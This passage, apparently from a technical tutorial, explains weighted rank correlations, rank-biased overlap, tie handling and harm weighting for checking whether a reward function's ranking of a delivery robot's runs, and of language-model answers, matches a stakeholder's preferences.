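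Some coefficients give each item a weight based on its ranks in both rankings, then multiply the weights of the two items in a pair. Lombardo shows that these coefficients need not average 0 for unrelated rankings. In a test on 1,382 films, a random order had an ordinary tau of 0.02 with the true order, but −0.28 with weights based on 1/rank and −0.53 with a quadratic version. The product is large when one item is near the top of one ranking and the other item is near the top of the other, and such pairs are usually discordant. Lombardo corrects for this by stretching the scale so that unrelated rankings score about 0. Vigna's coefficient and AP correlation don't need this correction because they take weights from one ranking at a time, so a random order is as likely to agree as to disagree on each pair.

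### Other top-weighted correlations

In 1998 Grace Shieh proposed a weighted tau that lets the user weight each pair of ranks in a reference ranking separately. Twenty runs would need 190 weights, so Shieh suggested giving each rank one weight and multiplying the two ranks' weights to get the weight for a pair. The coefficient in the earlier table that uses the product of 1/rank is of this kind. Shieh's tau has no rule for ties, and Yilmaz and colleagues object that the user has to invent the weights. Choosing the weights could be useful for a reward check, though, since an engineer may have good reasons to say which confusions matter most.

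Savage scores give more weight to the top of the ranking by replacing each rank with a score. With n items, the item at rank i gets the score 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n, and the coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. The six robot runs get 2.45, 1.45, 0.95, 0.62, 0.37 and 0.17. The gap between the first two is 1 and the gap between the last two is 0.2, so the top-swap function has a coefficient of 0.72 and the bottom-swap function 0.99.

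Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Weighting by Tying*, reduce the influence of a pair by treating it as partly tied. The user chooses a value from 0 to 1 for how sharply to distinguish each rank from the next. The distance between two ranks is the sum of the values between them, capped at 1. The degree to which a pair counts as concordant or discordant depends on the distance between its members in both rankings, and the remainder counts as a tie. The coefficient is gamma, which ignores ties.

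The method can stress any part of the ranking. Suppose an engineer sets the distance between ranks 1 and 2 to 0.2, between ranks 2 and 3 to 0.5, and between all later neighbours to 1. If each pair is weighted by the smaller of its two distances, the top-swap function scores 0.97 and the bottom-swap function 0.85. Every top-weighted coefficient puts the two functions in the opposite order. The bottom swap lowers the score more here because the engineer has specified that two good deliveries are hard to tell apart, while getting stuck is clearly different from hurting someone.

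Top weighting also increases the effect of near-ties at the top of the ranking. The top-swap function's weighted tau is 0.76 only because A and B differ by one point. With the one-point tolerance used earlier, it rises to 0.94, the same as the bottom-swap function's. *When rank order isn't enough* addresses a related problem in search evaluation with two correlations that account for whether score differences are statistically significant, one of them weighted towards the top. That approach needs repeated measurements for each item. With single recorded runs, the choice of tolerance can matter more near the top of the list than the choice of weights.

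## Rank-biased overlap

Tau, its weighted versions and AP correlation all count pairs, so both orderings have to contain the same trajectories. Lists from two search engines rarely contain the same documents, because each engine returns some that the other leaves out and both lists stop after ten or a thousand results. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists like these. RBO counts the items that the top parts of two lists share, and gives more weight to the top.

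### Agreement at each depth

Take the first d items of each list and let X_d be the number of items that appear in both. The agreement at depth d is the share of items in common, A_d = X_d/d. RBO is a weighted average of the agreement at every depth:

RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

The persistence p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the weights fall. The weights add up to 1, so RBO is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists.

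Persistence, p, is the probability that a reader comparing two pages of search results from the top down continues from one depth to the next. The reader stops at depth d with probability (1 − p)pᵈ⁻¹, which is the weight of A_d, so RBO is the expected agreement at the depth where the reader stops. The average stopping depth is 1/(1 − p), which is 2 for p = 0.5, 10 for p = 0.9 and 20 for p = 0.95.

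The first few items matter more than these depth weights suggest. An item that is first in both lists counts towards A₁, but it also makes up half of A₂, a third of A₃ and so on. Its total weight is

(1 − p)(1 + p/2 + p²/3 + …) = ((1 − p)/p) × ln(1/(1 − p))

or 69% for p = 0.5 and 26% for p = 0.9.

| Ranks | Weight of these depths, p = 0.5 | Weight of these items, p = 0.5 | Weight of these depths, p = 0.9 | Weight of these items, p = 0.9 |
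|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 69% | 10% | 26% |
| First three | 88% | 95% | 27% | 52% |
| First six | 98% | 99.6% | 47% | 72% |
| First ten | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 65% | 86% |

### Lists that stop early

The sum runs over infinitely many depths, so some assumption has to cover the items nobody has seen. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, use a pair of six-item lists to show the options:

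- First list: f, a, d, c, b, g
- Second list: a, f, d, g, c, e

The agreements at depths 1 to 6 are 0, 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. With p = 0.8, their weighted sum is 0.485. Stopping there would treat all later agreement as zero, which is impossible because the two lists already share five items.

The lower bound assumes that no unseen item ever matches. The five shared items remain, so the agreement falls slowly, to 5/7, 5/8 and so on, and the total is 0.619. The upper bound assumes that every unmatched item turns up in the other list as soon as possible. Agreement is then 1 from depth 7 onwards, and the total is 0.747. The extrapolated score assumes that the last observed agreement, 5/6, continues forever, which gives 0.703. For two lists of length k, its formula is

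RBO_EXT = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + … + pᵏ⁻¹A_k) + pᵏA_k

If one list is shorter, the extrapolation assumes that its missing items match at the rate observed where it ends. Webber and colleagues designed the bounds so that revealing more of the lists never decreases the lower bound or increases the upper bound.

The gap between the bounds depends on p and on the length of the lists. Two identical lists of ten have an upper bound of 1 but a lower bound of 0.86 for p = 0.9 and 0.67 for p = 0.95. In simulated data where the shorter list had at most 25 items, Corsi and Urbano found an average gap of 0.01 for p = 0.8, 0.06 for p = 0.9 and 0.20 for p = 0.95. For search-engine lists of about a thousand documents the gap was practically zero, which may be why most papers report the extrapolated score alone. A score computed from a stakeholder's list of ten runs should be reported with its bounds.

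### RBO on six robot runs

The robot example is a closed set, meaning that both orderings contain the same six runs and no others. The orderings' agreement is therefore 1 at every depth from 6 onwards, however the runs are ordered. For p = 0.9, those depths carry 59% of the weight (p⁵), so no ordering can score below 0.59.

| Reward function's order | Tau | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
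| B A C D E F (top-swap) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A B C D F E (bottom-swap) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| F A B C D E (injury first) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| B C D E F A (fast delivery last) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| D E F A B C | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| F E D C B A (reversed) | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Average over random orders | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

The top swap affects only A₁, which falls to 0, so the score equals p. The bottom swap affects only A₅, which falls to 4/5 and has little weight.

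For p = 0.9, a complete reversal still scores 0.68. So does any other order that puts the worst three runs in the first three places, such as D, E, F, A, B, C, because RBO depends only on how many runs the two top-d lists share, and reordering runs within the first three or last three places does not change that number. RBO is also symmetric in the two rankings, so it cannot distinguish putting an injury first from putting the best delivery last. The weighted Kendall coefficients can, if the engineer takes the weights from only one ranking.

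### Why the score is not a correlation

Unlike tau, RBO has no fixed score for a random order or an exact reversal. It was defined for infinite lists, which cannot be reversed because they have no last item. Vigna calls RBO's resemblance to the weighted Kendall approach superficial.

On a closed set of n runs, the average score for a random order is easy to work out. Each run in the reward function's top d has a d/n chance of being in the stakeholder's top d, so the expected agreement at depth d is d/n until it reaches 1. Putting this into the sum gives

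chance RBO = (1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p))

| Number of runs | Reversed, p = 0.5 | Chance, p = 0.5 | Reversed, p = 0.9 | Chance, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

A score of 0.70 with p = 0.9 is therefore worse than chance for six runs and very good for a hundred. Corsi and Urbano knew of no general reference value for RBO and saw this as an obstacle to interpreting its bounds. Dragnev's thesis on the problem, *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, treats the chance value as dependent on p, the length of the lists and the number of items they share.

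To use RBO on a closed set, an engineer can subtract the chance value from the score and divide the result by 1 minus the chance value. For p = 0.9, this gives 0.54 for the top swap, 0.94 for the bottom swap and −0.46 for the reversal. Chance agreement now scores 0, but the score for a reversal still changes with n and p.

Kriebel (2024), in *On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains*, removes the endless tail instead by stopping the sum at depth n, and divides by 1 − pⁿ so that identical rankings still score 1. With p = 0.9, the score for the six-run reversal falls from 0.68 to 0.32, and the score expected by chance falls to 0.53. In Kriebel's simulation with 1,000 items, an extrapolated form of the finite version differed from ordinary RBO by 0.01 on average at the same p, so the correction matters mostly for small sets like the robot's.

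Rank-biased alignment, a newer relative, does worse here. Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, include it in the rbstar software toolkit. The measure weights each shared item by p raised to the average of its two ranks. When the order of six runs is reversed, every run has an average rank of 3.5, and with p = 0.9 the upper score is 0.99.

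### Three treatments of ties

If three runs tie for places 4 to 6, it is unclear which of them to include at depth 5. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano describe three ways to handle such ties, which they call the w-, a- and b-variants.

The w-variant treats ties as Webber and colleagues originally did. The whole tied group enters at its first place, so the top four contains six runs. Since the two lists may have different numbers of items at the same depth, the agreement becomes twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in both lists down to that depth.

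The a-variant averages over every way of breaking the ties, as tau-a does. Two of the three tied runs will be in the top five, so each counts as 2/3 of an item at depth 5. If c and c′ are an item's fractions in the two lists, the agreement is

A_d = Σ cc′ / d

The b-variant has the same numerator but corrects for ties in the denominator, like tau-b:

A_d = Σ cc′ / √(Σ c² × Σ c′²)

Three cases from the section on ties give these scores for p = 0.9:

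| Case | w | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward pays only for A | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Both tie B, C and D | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Reward gives all six the same return | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

A constant reward scores exactly at chance under the a-variant and above chance under the other two. An engineer who did not know the chance value would not notice a problem from any of these scores, but would from a tau-a of 0.

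Corsi and Urbano recommend the w-variant when tied items are equal and the a-variant when they have an order that is unknown. In that first paper, they also offered the b-variant for cases where the score should be corrected for the information that ties remove.

To see how much the treatment of ties matters, they compared pairs of search-engine rankings from the 2009 to 2014 Web tracks of TREC. Of 12,750 pairs, 9,256 contained ties. Treating ties explicitly changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 12% of these comparisons, and by more than 0.1 in about 4%. The average change was tiny, but in the most extreme case the w- and b-variants differed by 1 from RBO with randomly broken ties. The biggest changes came from lists in which most documents were tied or the ties were near the top. In simulated lists, which were shorter and had about half their items tied, the score changed by more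 than 0.01 about 70% of the time. A reward function that outputs a few round numbers produces rankings more like the simulated lists.

### How far ties widen the uncertainty

The a-variant gives an average but not the spread around it. Later in 2024, Corsi and Urbano published procedures for finding the tie-breaks with the lowest and highest RBO. They have not proved that the procedures always work, but the results matched an exhaustive search on 100,000 simulated pairs.

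They added ties to the six-item lists from the earlier example, with square brackets around each tied group:

- First list: f, a, [d, c, b], g
- Second list: [a, f, d], [g, c], e

The ties can be broken in 72 ways. Across these, the extrapolated score averages 0.688 and ranges from 0.555 to 0.929. Allowing for unseen items as well widens the range to 0.471 to 0.973. The bounds for unseen items alone are only 0.128 apart, so reporting only those would miss most of the uncertainty.

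On the TREC data, the full range was wider than 0.01 in about 14% of comparisons, and wider than 0.1 in about half of those. One comparison was between a search system and a faster version of it. Suppose the developers had no relevance judgments and wanted an RBO of at least 0.99 before switching. The lower bound met that threshold on 44 of 50 search topics when it accounted only for unseen documents, and on 37 when it also accounted for ties. Accuracy had stayed the same on 49 topics, so the wider bounds would have encouraged more caution than necessary. Corsi and Urbano accept that worst-case bounds can be too conservative and suggest estimating how likely each score is. *A Probabilistic Account of the Uncertainty Due to Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Chládek, 2025) works on estimating that distribution efficiently.

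The later paper also corrects the first paper's formula for the a-variant's extrapolated score, which did not quite give the average over all tie-breaks when the lists had different lengths. Rbstar uses the averaging approach too, although Moffat was one of RBO's three inventors and their original paper placed the whole tied group at its first rank.

Corsi and Urbano now strongly discourage the b-variant. In the tied example it gives 0.788, well above the average of 0.688. It gives 1 when two lists tie the same items, even though the hidden orders could differ. It can also exceed the score of the best tie-break. When one list is a, [b, c, d] and the other is a, e, [b, c, d], the b-variant gives 0.869 and the best tie-break gives 0.831.

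They say that the same arguments count against tau-b, which the TAC uses and which R, SciPy and MATLAB compute by default. The first two do, if a tie hides an order. The third does not carry over to two complete rankings of the same runs. Breaking every tie in the other ranking's favour turns all the tied pairs into concordant ones, and the resulting tau is at least as high as gamma. When the score is positive, tau-b is never higher than gamma, so it cannot exceed the best tie-break. (When the score is negative, the best tie-break is still at least as high.)

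### Reward checks that suit RBO

RBO is best suited to comparing two short lists drawn from a large pool of recorded runs. Suppose an archive holds 5,000 deliveries. The reward function ranks them all, and a stakeholder names the ten best in order. With p = 0.9, the first ten ranks carry 86% of the weight, and the chance score is only 0.002, so a score near 0 means the lists are almost unrelated.

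Say the reward function's top ten contains the stakeholder's first eight runs, in the right order, and two runs that the stakeholder did not list. Tau on the eight shared runs is 1 wherever the two extra runs are. RBO depends on where they are:

| Position of the two unlisted runs | Lower bound | Extrapolated RBO | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places 1 and 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Places 9 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

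In the first case, the recordings are worth checking closely. The two runs that the reward function ranks highest may show the robot collecting points in a way nobody intended, such as dropping parcels at the wrong door. Entering more of the reward function's ranking can narrow the bounds, because it shows how far down the ranking the stakeholder's other two choices are.

RBO can also handle runs that only one side can rank. For example, if a sensor failed during some deliveries, the reward function may have no return for them, but the stakeholder can still judge them from the video.

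All of this assumes that a run missing from the stakeholder's list belongs below the runs on it. But a stakeholder is unlikely to watch all 5,000 videos, and a run they never saw could be better than all ten on the list. A more realistic plan is to show them perhaps fifty clips, combining the runs that the reward function ranks highest with a random sample of the rest, and to restrict both rankings to those fifty. The chance score is then 0.20 for p = 0.9, and the engineer should report it with the result.

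The lists can start from the worst run instead. For the six robot runs with p = 0.9, this exchanges the two scores, so the top-swap function gets 0.99 and the bottom-swap function gets 0.90. With a large archive, lists of the ten worst runs, unlike lists of excellent deliveries, would show whether the reward function and the stakeholder agree about which accidents are most serious.

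## Whether agreement at the top should count more

The bottom-swap reward function ranks an injury above getting stuck, and the top-swap function ranks a slow delivery above a fast one. Top-weighted statistics give the bottom-swap function the higher score. The usual defence is that training pushes an agent towards the behaviour with the highest return, so errors in ranking behaviours it will never choose matter little. This defence is weaker when the best options are unavailable or the agent is still learning.

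### Choosing from more than two options

If a robot chooses between two random runs by picking the one with the higher return, and there are no ties, pairwise accuracy is the chance that it picks the run the stakeholder prefers. A robot usually has more than two options, so the table shows how often it would pick the best available run from a random selection of the six. The table includes two reward functions from earlier sections. "Worst-first" ranks F, the injury, first and leaves the other runs in order, and "best-last" ranks A, the fast delivery, last.

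| Reward function | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | All 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-swap | 93% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Bottom-swap | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Worst-first | 67% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Best-last | 67% | 50% | 33% | 0% |

The top-swap function fails whenever A and B are both available, which becomes more likely as the number of options grows. The bottom-swap function fails only when E and F are the only options. With many options, at least one is usually good, so the order of the bad ones rarely matters.

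### Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which developers train with reward models, learned reward functions that score the model's answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how the location of a reward model's errors affects the result. They assume that the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an answer's quality is also the share of the original answers that it beats. Training multiplies the probability of an answer with score u by e^(u/β) and then rescales, where a smaller β means stronger training. If the scores are also spread evenly, the trained model's win rate against the original is

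win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of an answer that the reward model scores u. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. The formula gives these win rates for a reward model that reverses the order within one half of the answers:

| Reward model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
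| Correct order | 58% | 90% | 99% |
| Bottom half reversed | 57% | 90% | 99% |
| Top half reversed | 56% | 60% | 51% |

An untrained model would have a win rate of 50%. After weak training, reversing the order of either half of the answers has about the same effect. After strong training, reversing the top half removes nearly all the benefit, while reversing the bottom half has almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that, as training continues, the win rate quickly approaches the best possible even if the reward model orders only the best 10% of answers correctly.

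They then tested this with rubrics, which are grading checklists. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and revised it after comparing pairs of answers from either a stronger model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or a weaker one (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics, and GPT-4.1 judged its answers against those of Qwen3-8B. They also measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of high-quality and low-quality answers.

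| Rubric revised using | Accuracy, high-quality pairs | Accuracy, low-quality pairs | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One weaker pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One stronger pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four stronger pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
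| Four stronger, more varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Accuracy can fall below 50% because ties count as errors. The most useful comparison is between one weaker pair and one stronger pair. The stronger pair made the rubric less accurate on low-quality answers but more accurate on high-quality ones, and the trained model did better in all three domains. The last row fits this pattern less well, because win rates rose while accuracy on high-quality answers fell slightly. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of the rubrics, but it doesn't show whether human judges would see the same gains.

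An earlier experiment suggests that which ranking errors matter depends on the training method. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of deliberately reversed labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward. They looked for the pairs of answers on which a reward model's accuracy best predicted how much performance would suffer. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, these pairs combined a high-ranked answer with a middling one. With best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, they combined a middling answer with a low-ranked one. They suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so the model reaches the range where the order of good answers matters. This matches the formula, in which the top of the ranking matters more as training gets stronger.

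*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which reward errors slow or misdirect training. A high reward for a poor answer is harmful because the model learns to produce that answer. Errors are mostly harmless if the answer's reward is below the average the model already earns, since training does not push the model towards that answer. Errors on answers the model almost never produces also have little effect. The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt.

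The researchers used this to define a harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a misranked pair as an error if the worse answer's reward is below the model's current average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help. These results weakly support the idea that ordinary accuracy is misleading because of errors among rarely chosen behaviours.

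### When the good options are gone

Weighted tau, AP correlation and RBO all make the bottom-swap function look safer than tau does, although its one error concerns an injury.

The table of random options may also understate how often this error occurs, because options do not disappear at random. A blocked corridor can leave the robot with only E and F. If this happens on one trip in a thousand, then over 10,000 trips a robot trained on the bottom-swap function would knock over about ten people, while one trained on the top-swap function would make up to 10,000 slow deliveries. Few stakeholders would consider the slow deliveries worse.

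Harm-aware accuracy can miss the same problem. If an untrained robot produces all six runs equally often, its average return under the bottom-swap function is −14.3. The injury's return of −50 is below that, so the measure doesn't count the reversal of E and F as an error. But in a blocked corridor, where E and F are the only options and equally likely, the average is −55. The injury is now above average, so the measure counts the reversal as an error. Shang and colleagues calculate the average separately for each prompt, so an engineer adapting their measure should do the same for each situation the robot may face.

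A reward check based only on excellent behaviour may also give little reason to write penalties. In Zhang and colleagues' health rubrics, 57% of the revisions that added penalties or prohibitions came from the weaker answers. The evidence is mixed, however, because 55% of the revisions that added risk analysis or safety constraints came from the stronger answers.

### Poor behaviour during learning

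A robot in training makes many bad runs before it makes good ones, which Muslimani and colleagues give as a reason to score the whole ordering. They argue that judging a reward function only by the best behaviour it leads to is too narrow for online reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns while it does the job and its performance over its whole lifetime matters. Two reward functions can favour the same final behaviour but rank earlier behaviours differently. For example, the bottom-swap function could eventually produce a robot that makes fast deliveries, but the robot could learn to push through crowded corridors before it learned to avoid them.

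The middle of the ranking can also affect whether the model learns to give the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time at a mediocre answer if the model starts out much more likely to produce it than the best one. In one of their simulations, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Trained on these rewards, the model first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled there. When the researchers lowered the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the model went straight to the best answer.

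They found something similar when training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. An instruction might be to start the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model trained with the half-point reward sometimes learned only that one, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward could learn both. In some other cases, the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

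These results support Muslimani and colleagues' view that intermediate behaviour matters, but they don't show that a reward with a more faithful ordering always trains a better model. Suppose a stakeholder prefers following both instructions to following one, and one to none. The half-point reward reproduces this order, so its tau is 1, while the all-or-nothing reward ties the last two and has a tau-a of 0.67. Yet the all-or-nothing reward sometimes trained the better model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks perfectly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Changing the rank weights doesn't solve this problem, because a perfect ranking scores 1 with any weights.

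### When the top runs are equally good

Top weighting also assumes that differences among the best runs are real. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models can separate good answers from bad ones well and still give different scores to equally good answers. It says these differences are harmful because training optimizes for them. In the robot example, additive hyperbolic weights give the pair A–B 12% of the total weight, more than any other pair. If the stakeholder chose A over B only because the questionnaire required an answer, the weighted score depends most on a comparison that doesn't reflect a real preference.

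Zhang and colleagues instead want reward models to distinguish excellent answers from great ones. Each position can be right for some pairs. In one of their medical examples, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to mention urgent imaging, which only one answer met. Those answers really did differ in quality. An engineer can check for such a difference by asking the stakeholder why the preferred run is better.

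Even if errors at the top matter most, a top-weighted score may not reveal them better than tau. Wen and colleagues compared several measures on sets of five answers per prompt, including two from search evaluation. NDCG gives good items less credit the lower they appear, and mean reciprocal rank normally depends on how high the first correct item appears. The table shows how well each measure predicted the loss in performance, as a Spearman rank correlation.

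| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.650 | 0.675 |

The differences are small compared with the reported spreads of about 0.02 to 0.04, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the top-weighted measures. It is not a strong test of longer rankings, since five answers leave few positions to weight differently.

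### Whose top

The top of the stakeholder's ranking may not be the top of the reward function's ranking, so weighted tau can depend on which ranking sets the weights. Suppose one reward function moves the stakeholder's worst item to first place, and another moves the best item to last place, with the other items left in order. Both have the same unweighted tau. If the weights come from the stakeholder's ranks, weighted tau is 0.49 for the first and −0.05 for the second. The two scores swap if the weights come from the reward function's ranks.

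A robot that maximises the worst-first reward knocks someone over whenever it can. A robot that maximises the best-last reward makes slow deliveries, which the stakeholder ranks second. Weighting agreement by the stakeholder's ranks gives the worst-first reward the higher score, although it is much more dangerous, because the run in which the robot knocks someone over is last in the stakeholder's ordering and so gets little weight.

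If top weighting is meant to predict what training will produce, the weights should come from the reward function's ranks. Zhang and colleagues' formula does this, since the factor e^(u/β) depends on the reward model's score and not on the answer's true quality. Shang and colleagues' categories also depend on the reward model's scores. Weights from the stakeholder's ranks suit other purposes, such as checking whether a reward function can find the best runs in an archive.

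Vigna separates the choice of weights from the choice of ranking, so an outside ranking of importance can supply the ranks. The stakeholder's order is the standard for judging the reward function, but it doesn't suit this purpose because it shows which runs are good, not which ones the robot will pursue. Averaging over both rankings doesn't help either, because it gives the two reward functions the same score.

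The experiments on language models provide little evidence about rewards like worst-first. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical examples of partial errors reverse the order within the best answers or within the worst, so no terrible answer reaches the top. Their accuracy tests and those of Wen and colleagues group answers by actual quality or by the model that wrote them. A reward model could do well on pairs of excellent answers and still give its highest score to an answer outside the test.

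Taking weights from the reward function's ranks does not lower the bottom-swap function's score, because E and F are at the bottom of both rankings.

### Scoring what an optimiser would choose

A simpler check is to record the stakeholder's rank for the reward function's first choice. This gives 2 for top-swap, 1 for bottom-swap, 6 for worst-first and 2 for best-last. It separates worst-first from best-last without needing weights.

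An engineer who cares about the first choice should measure it directly, because pairwise accuracy is a poor substitute. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, reports 70% pairwise accuracy for one leading model, but even the strongest model picked the best of four answers only about 49% of the time. This gap alone doesn't prove that errors are concentrated at the top, because picking the best of four requires three correct comparisons. If each were right 70% of the time independently, all three would be right only 34% of the time.

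The top-ranked run depends on which runs are available, so the engineer should repeat the check for situations the robot may face. The bottom-swap function ranks the fast delivery first among all six runs, but ranks the return without delivering first among D, E and F. With only E and F, it ranks the injury first, which a single check on all six runs would have missed.

An engineer who plans to test several options before choosing one can score the whole shortlist. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) examines methods that use past data to estimate how well new policies would perform. In one of its examples, one method underrates good policies and another overrates bad ones. Both have the same rank correlation with the policies' true performance (0.413), the same average squared error and the same first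 choice. But the second method's shortlist of three includes worse policies, so testing that shortlist on real users would be riskier.

*SCOPE-RL* (2023), a software library for this kind of evaluation, reports the best, worst and mean performance on the shortlist, along with its standard deviation. Using the stakeholder's ranks, where 1 is best, the shortlists of three from the two robot rewards compare as follows:

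| Reward function | Shortlist | Best rank | Worst rank | Mean rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-first | F, A, B | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2.16 |
| Best-last | B, C, D | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.82 |

The means are equal, and the best rank is better for worst-first. Only the worst rank and the standard deviation show the danger. Kiyohara and colleagues combine risk and return by taking the best performance on the shortlist, subtracting the existing policy's performance, and dividing by the standard deviation. This ratio does not measure safety. In another of their examples, where the existing policy was already very good, a method that rated policies at random scored higher than a cautious one because it was more likely to find an improvement. For a robot that can injure people, the worst rank is easier to interpret.

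### Separate scores and harm weights

A single score can hide where the errors are, so the table gives tau separately for pairs within the three deliveries (A, B and C), pairs within the three failures (D, E and F), and the nine pairs that compare a delivery with a failure. The last row gives a weighted tau in which pairs that include F have a weight of 10 and all other pairs have a weight of 1.

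| Score | Top-swap | Bottom-swap | Worst-first | Best-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau within deliveries | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Tau within failures | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| Tau between deliveries and failures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Tau with weight 10 for F | 0.97 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.53 |

The separate scores show which kind of mistake each reward function makes. With three pairs in each group and no ties, each score can take only four values, so the scores are more useful for locating a problem than for judging how serious it is. A bottom-weighted coefficient is another way to focus on failures. *A General Class of Weighted Rank Correlation Measures* (2020) describes coefficients that can emphasise either end of the ranking.

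Weighting items by harm adds information that ranks lack. The lowest-ranked delivery might be one with a scuffed box or one in which someone got hurt. Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, proposed weighting individual items as well as positions, because moving a highly relevant search result should count as a larger error than moving an irrelevant one. In a reward check, an item's weight can represent the harm of misplacing it.

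The pairs with F carry 50 of the 60 units of weight. The top-swap function reverses one unit of weight, so its score is (59 − 1)/60 = 0.97. The bottom-swap function reverses ten units, so its score is (50 − 10)/60 = 0.67. To calculate this in SciPy, the engineer can give F rank 0 in the rank array, give the other runs higher numbers, and supply a weight function that returns 9.5 for rank 0 and 0.5 for every other rank. SciPy adds the two weights by default, so each pair with F gets 10 and each other pair gets 1.

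The number 10 is a judgment, but lotteries can help the stakeholder make it. Suppose they are indifferent between D, a return without delivering, and a gamble with a 99% chance of A, a fast delivery, and a 1% chance of F, an injury. If A has a penalty of 0 and D has a penalty of 10, F must have a penalty of 1,000. Similar questions might give B a penalty of 1, C a penalty of 3 and E a penalty of 20. The difference between two runs' penalties is then the loss from choosing the worse one, and can serve as the pair's weight.

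With these weights, top-swap scores almost exactly 1, bottom-swap 0.61, worst-first −0.96 and best-last 0.59. Best-last scores slightly lower than bottom-swap because it reverses A and F, the pair with the largest weight. But a robot would rarely have only a fast delivery and an injury to choose between, whereas a blocked corridor could easily force a choice between E and F. If the engineer can estimate how often each choice will arise, each pair's weight should be the harm multiplied by that frequency.

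Even very large harm weights may not make one dangerous error produce a low score. If pairs with F have weight w and the others have weight 1, the bottom-swap function scores

1 − 2w / (5w + 10)

which never falls below 0.6, because the function still orders the other four pairs with F correctly. For errors that no number of correct pairs should offset, the stakeholder can list the pairs that a reward function must get right, such as getting stuck against knocking someone over. The engineer would then reject any reward function that reverses or ties one of them, whatever its average score.

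## Sample size and confidence intervals

If an engineer records 12 new runs and scores the same reward function on them, tau will probably change. The standard error is the standard deviation of tau over many such samples. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of those samples. Neither is meaningful until the engineer decides what would be new in each sample, which could be the trajectories, the pairs or the people.

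### Trajectories, pairs or people

If the six robot runs were the only outcomes that mattered, the bottom-swap function's tau of 0.87 would be exact. More often, the runs are a sample of the thousands that the robot could produce. The true tau is then the probability that the reward function and the stakeholder agree on the order of two random runs from that population, minus the probability that they disagree.

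When a reward function will serve many users and the engineer has asked only a few, the sample size is the number of users asked. Suppose five users rank the same runs, and the reward function's taus with them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.64, with a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.98. Having these five users rank more runs would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the variation is between users.

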